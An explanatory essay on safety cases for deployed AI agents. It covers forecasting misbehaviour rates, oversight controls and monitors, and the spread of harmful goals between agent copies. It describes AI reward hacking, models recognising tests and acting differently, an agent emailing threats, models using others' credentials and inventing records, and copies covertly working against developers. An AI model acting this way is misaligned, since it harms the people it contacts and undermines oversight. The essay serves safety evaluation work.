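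For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. It did better where the rates had changed considerably, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A company with a limit of one in a million would want a forecast of about one in 5 million to allow for ordinary errors, and one in 21 million to allow for an error as large as this one. Confirming such a low rate directly would take many millions of trials without a single case.

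New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still. The researchers set out to test whether any would appear in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. At 10 million replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur about 300 times daily.

The method may be weakest at detecting slow drift, because it replaces only one reply and takes the earlier ones from an older model. Suppose a new model gradually becomes more flattering over fifty exchanges. If the older model stayed sensible in the conversations used for the test, the new model would never reach the state that its own replies would have produced. Early experiments with several simulated turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, and the older conversations weren't the main source of the largest errors. That is reassuring about the misbehaviour the researchers tracked, but a developer should still run long conversations in which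 the new model writes every reply from the first exchange.

Testing an agent also requires simulating the software and people it interacts with. OpenAI uses a separate language model to imitate the responses of the software tools an agent calls, based on recordings from the original session. An email agent would need simulated strangers who take offence, refuse and write back. If these strangers don't behave like real people, the agent may recognise the test and act differently.

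#### Limits on the harm

The company could require the owner's approval before the agent first writes to a stranger, prevent it from searching for personal information about the people it emails, and cap the number of new people it can contact in a day. Requiring approval reduces $s$, and the cap limits the damage one bad character can do before anyone notices.

Engineers can test these restrictions by trying to get around them. OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", which check whether a model can bypass simpler and weaker versions of the controls. If it can't, the real controls will probably hold. Approval needs a different test because it relies on a person. The company could place threatening drafts among ordinary ones and count how many the owners approve.

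A study may overstate how many threats owners catch, because owners in a study are likely to pay more attention than owners six months later. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh usually told it to respond without asking. A second check, such as a monitor that reads outgoing email, would help, but the owner and the monitor may miss the same messages. Suppose owners miss 10% of threats and the monitor misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of threats get past both, or 73 a year at 10 attempts a day. If the monitor misses every threat that the owners miss, 10% get past both, or 365 a year. A politely worded threat could easily get past both, so the company should test the checks together.

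This step does little to protect someone who only talks to a chatbot, because the harm comes from the chatbot's words, which restrictions on email or web searches don't limit. A safety case for a chatbot would have to rely much more on the rate and on detection.

#### Detection after release

To show that it would notice problems, the company could plant artificial threats in its monitoring system and measure how many the system finds and how long staff take to respond. It would also need an easy way for strangers to complain, since the person who receives a threat may be the only one who knows about it.

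Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. But an email arrives in seconds, so an alert issued after it is sent can only protect later recipients. The time $t$ is also measured from when the harm begins, which may be long before the first detection. OpenAI warns that rare failures can take prolonged observation to find and that monitors may miss some misbehaviour altogether.

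Successful safeguards can also hide a problem. If owners reject nearly every threatening draft, few threats reach anyone, and the company may conclude that the model has improved and relax the approval rule. To avoid this, it should count the drafts that owners reject as well as the emails that go out.

### Characters that spread between agents

The combined argument assumes that agents behave much the same a month after release as they did in testing. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* challenges this assumption. The post is mainly about models that AI companies use internally, and about the possibility that many copies of a model consistently work against the company that made it, which is a worse outcome than rude emails.

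In the scenario it describes, a model begins with mostly good motives. One copy then receives an unusually ambitious real-world task and adopts a dangerous goal that never appeared in testing. It passes the goal on through shared code, posts on the internet, or altered prompts and memory files. The model doesn't need to deceive its testers, because the tests never put it in the situation that brings out the goal. The author therefore expects that spreading a goal after release will require less ability than sustaining deception through training and testing.

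User-induced characters can escape tests in the same way, except that a settings file brings them out instead of an ambitious task. But part of the argument doesn't apply to them. Unlike an agent with a large long-term goal, the pirate captain has no reason to recruit other agents to help him. His manner could spread only by accident, if other agents read his messages and continued in the same style.

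Redwood's real-world example, Grok's MechaHitler posts, is only moderately strong because Grok's instructions to match the tone of other posts probably made the behavior spread more easily than it would among most agents. The author also thinks consistent adversarial misalignment is quite unlikely at present, because models are still unreliable and poor at long-term planning and stealth.

A simple model shows why even accidental spread matters. Suppose each agent that takes on a harmful character passes it to $R$ others on average. If $R$ is below 1, a single case eventually leads to a total of

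$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

cases. At $R = 0.5$ the total is 2, and at $R = 0.9$ it is 10. At 1 or above, the character can keep spreading until somebody intervenes or it runs out of agents. Tests of agents working alone can estimate how often the first case occurs, but they can't measure $R$. In the combined argument, the company would have to replace $r$ with $r/(1-R)$, and it would need tests in which many agents read each other's messages and files.

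Redwood found little about this in companies' published risk assessments. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed it, but the documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the risk of losing control overall but didn't cover spread after release. Shah and colleagues had left "goal drift" for future work.

Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos couldn't plan and carry out such a scheme without somebody noticing. The post's author largely agrees but expects this to stop being true soon. The author is also sceptical of the argument that a new model is safe because earlier ones never spread bad goals, since a more capable model might be able to.

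That criticism is weaker for the pirate captain. His threat required no new ability, so a long record of harmless captains would be decent evidence about the next model if owners and features stayed the same. A new feature that let agents share memories would undermine that evidence, even if the model hadn't changed.

Redwood recommends that Anthropic treat spread after release as a separate risk and consider in its overall assessment whether a model's motives stay stable. A company with a consumer agent could similarly repeat its tests on agents that have been running for months, with their accumulated memories and edited settings files.

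### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

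The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, track how often models recognise tests, and set a level of recognition at which work must stop. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said they don't extend to internal or external use, so a developer could follow all of them without considering what a customer might write in a settings file.

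OpenAI's proposed review process would be worth copying for consumer products. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. An email company could apply the same rule to settings files, switching off new ones if nobody responded to a sudden increase in threats.

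By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The company relies heavily on containment during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as more people gain access. Characters that users bring out mostly appear at that later stage, when a model needs contact with the outside world to be useful.

OpenAI also plans to make "adversarial auditing" a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Other AI agents change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch what it does and adapt their next attempt. These agents have already found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. A developer could tell the agents to write only harmless personality files. That would make the search much more relevant to ordinary users, though it still wouldn't show how often such failures occur.

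Outsiders will examine some of this evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developer. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training, which is the task most relevant to harmful characters. For example, it could check whether the tests include long conversations and settings files that people wrote for fun.

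At the end of November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Better monitoring would help with the detection step for an email agent. But a company can also create new risks without a more capable model, by adding a personality setting to an agent it already sells. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a significant new feature can require a fresh review only if it might take the product past a capability threshold, which a personality setting almost certainly wouldn't.
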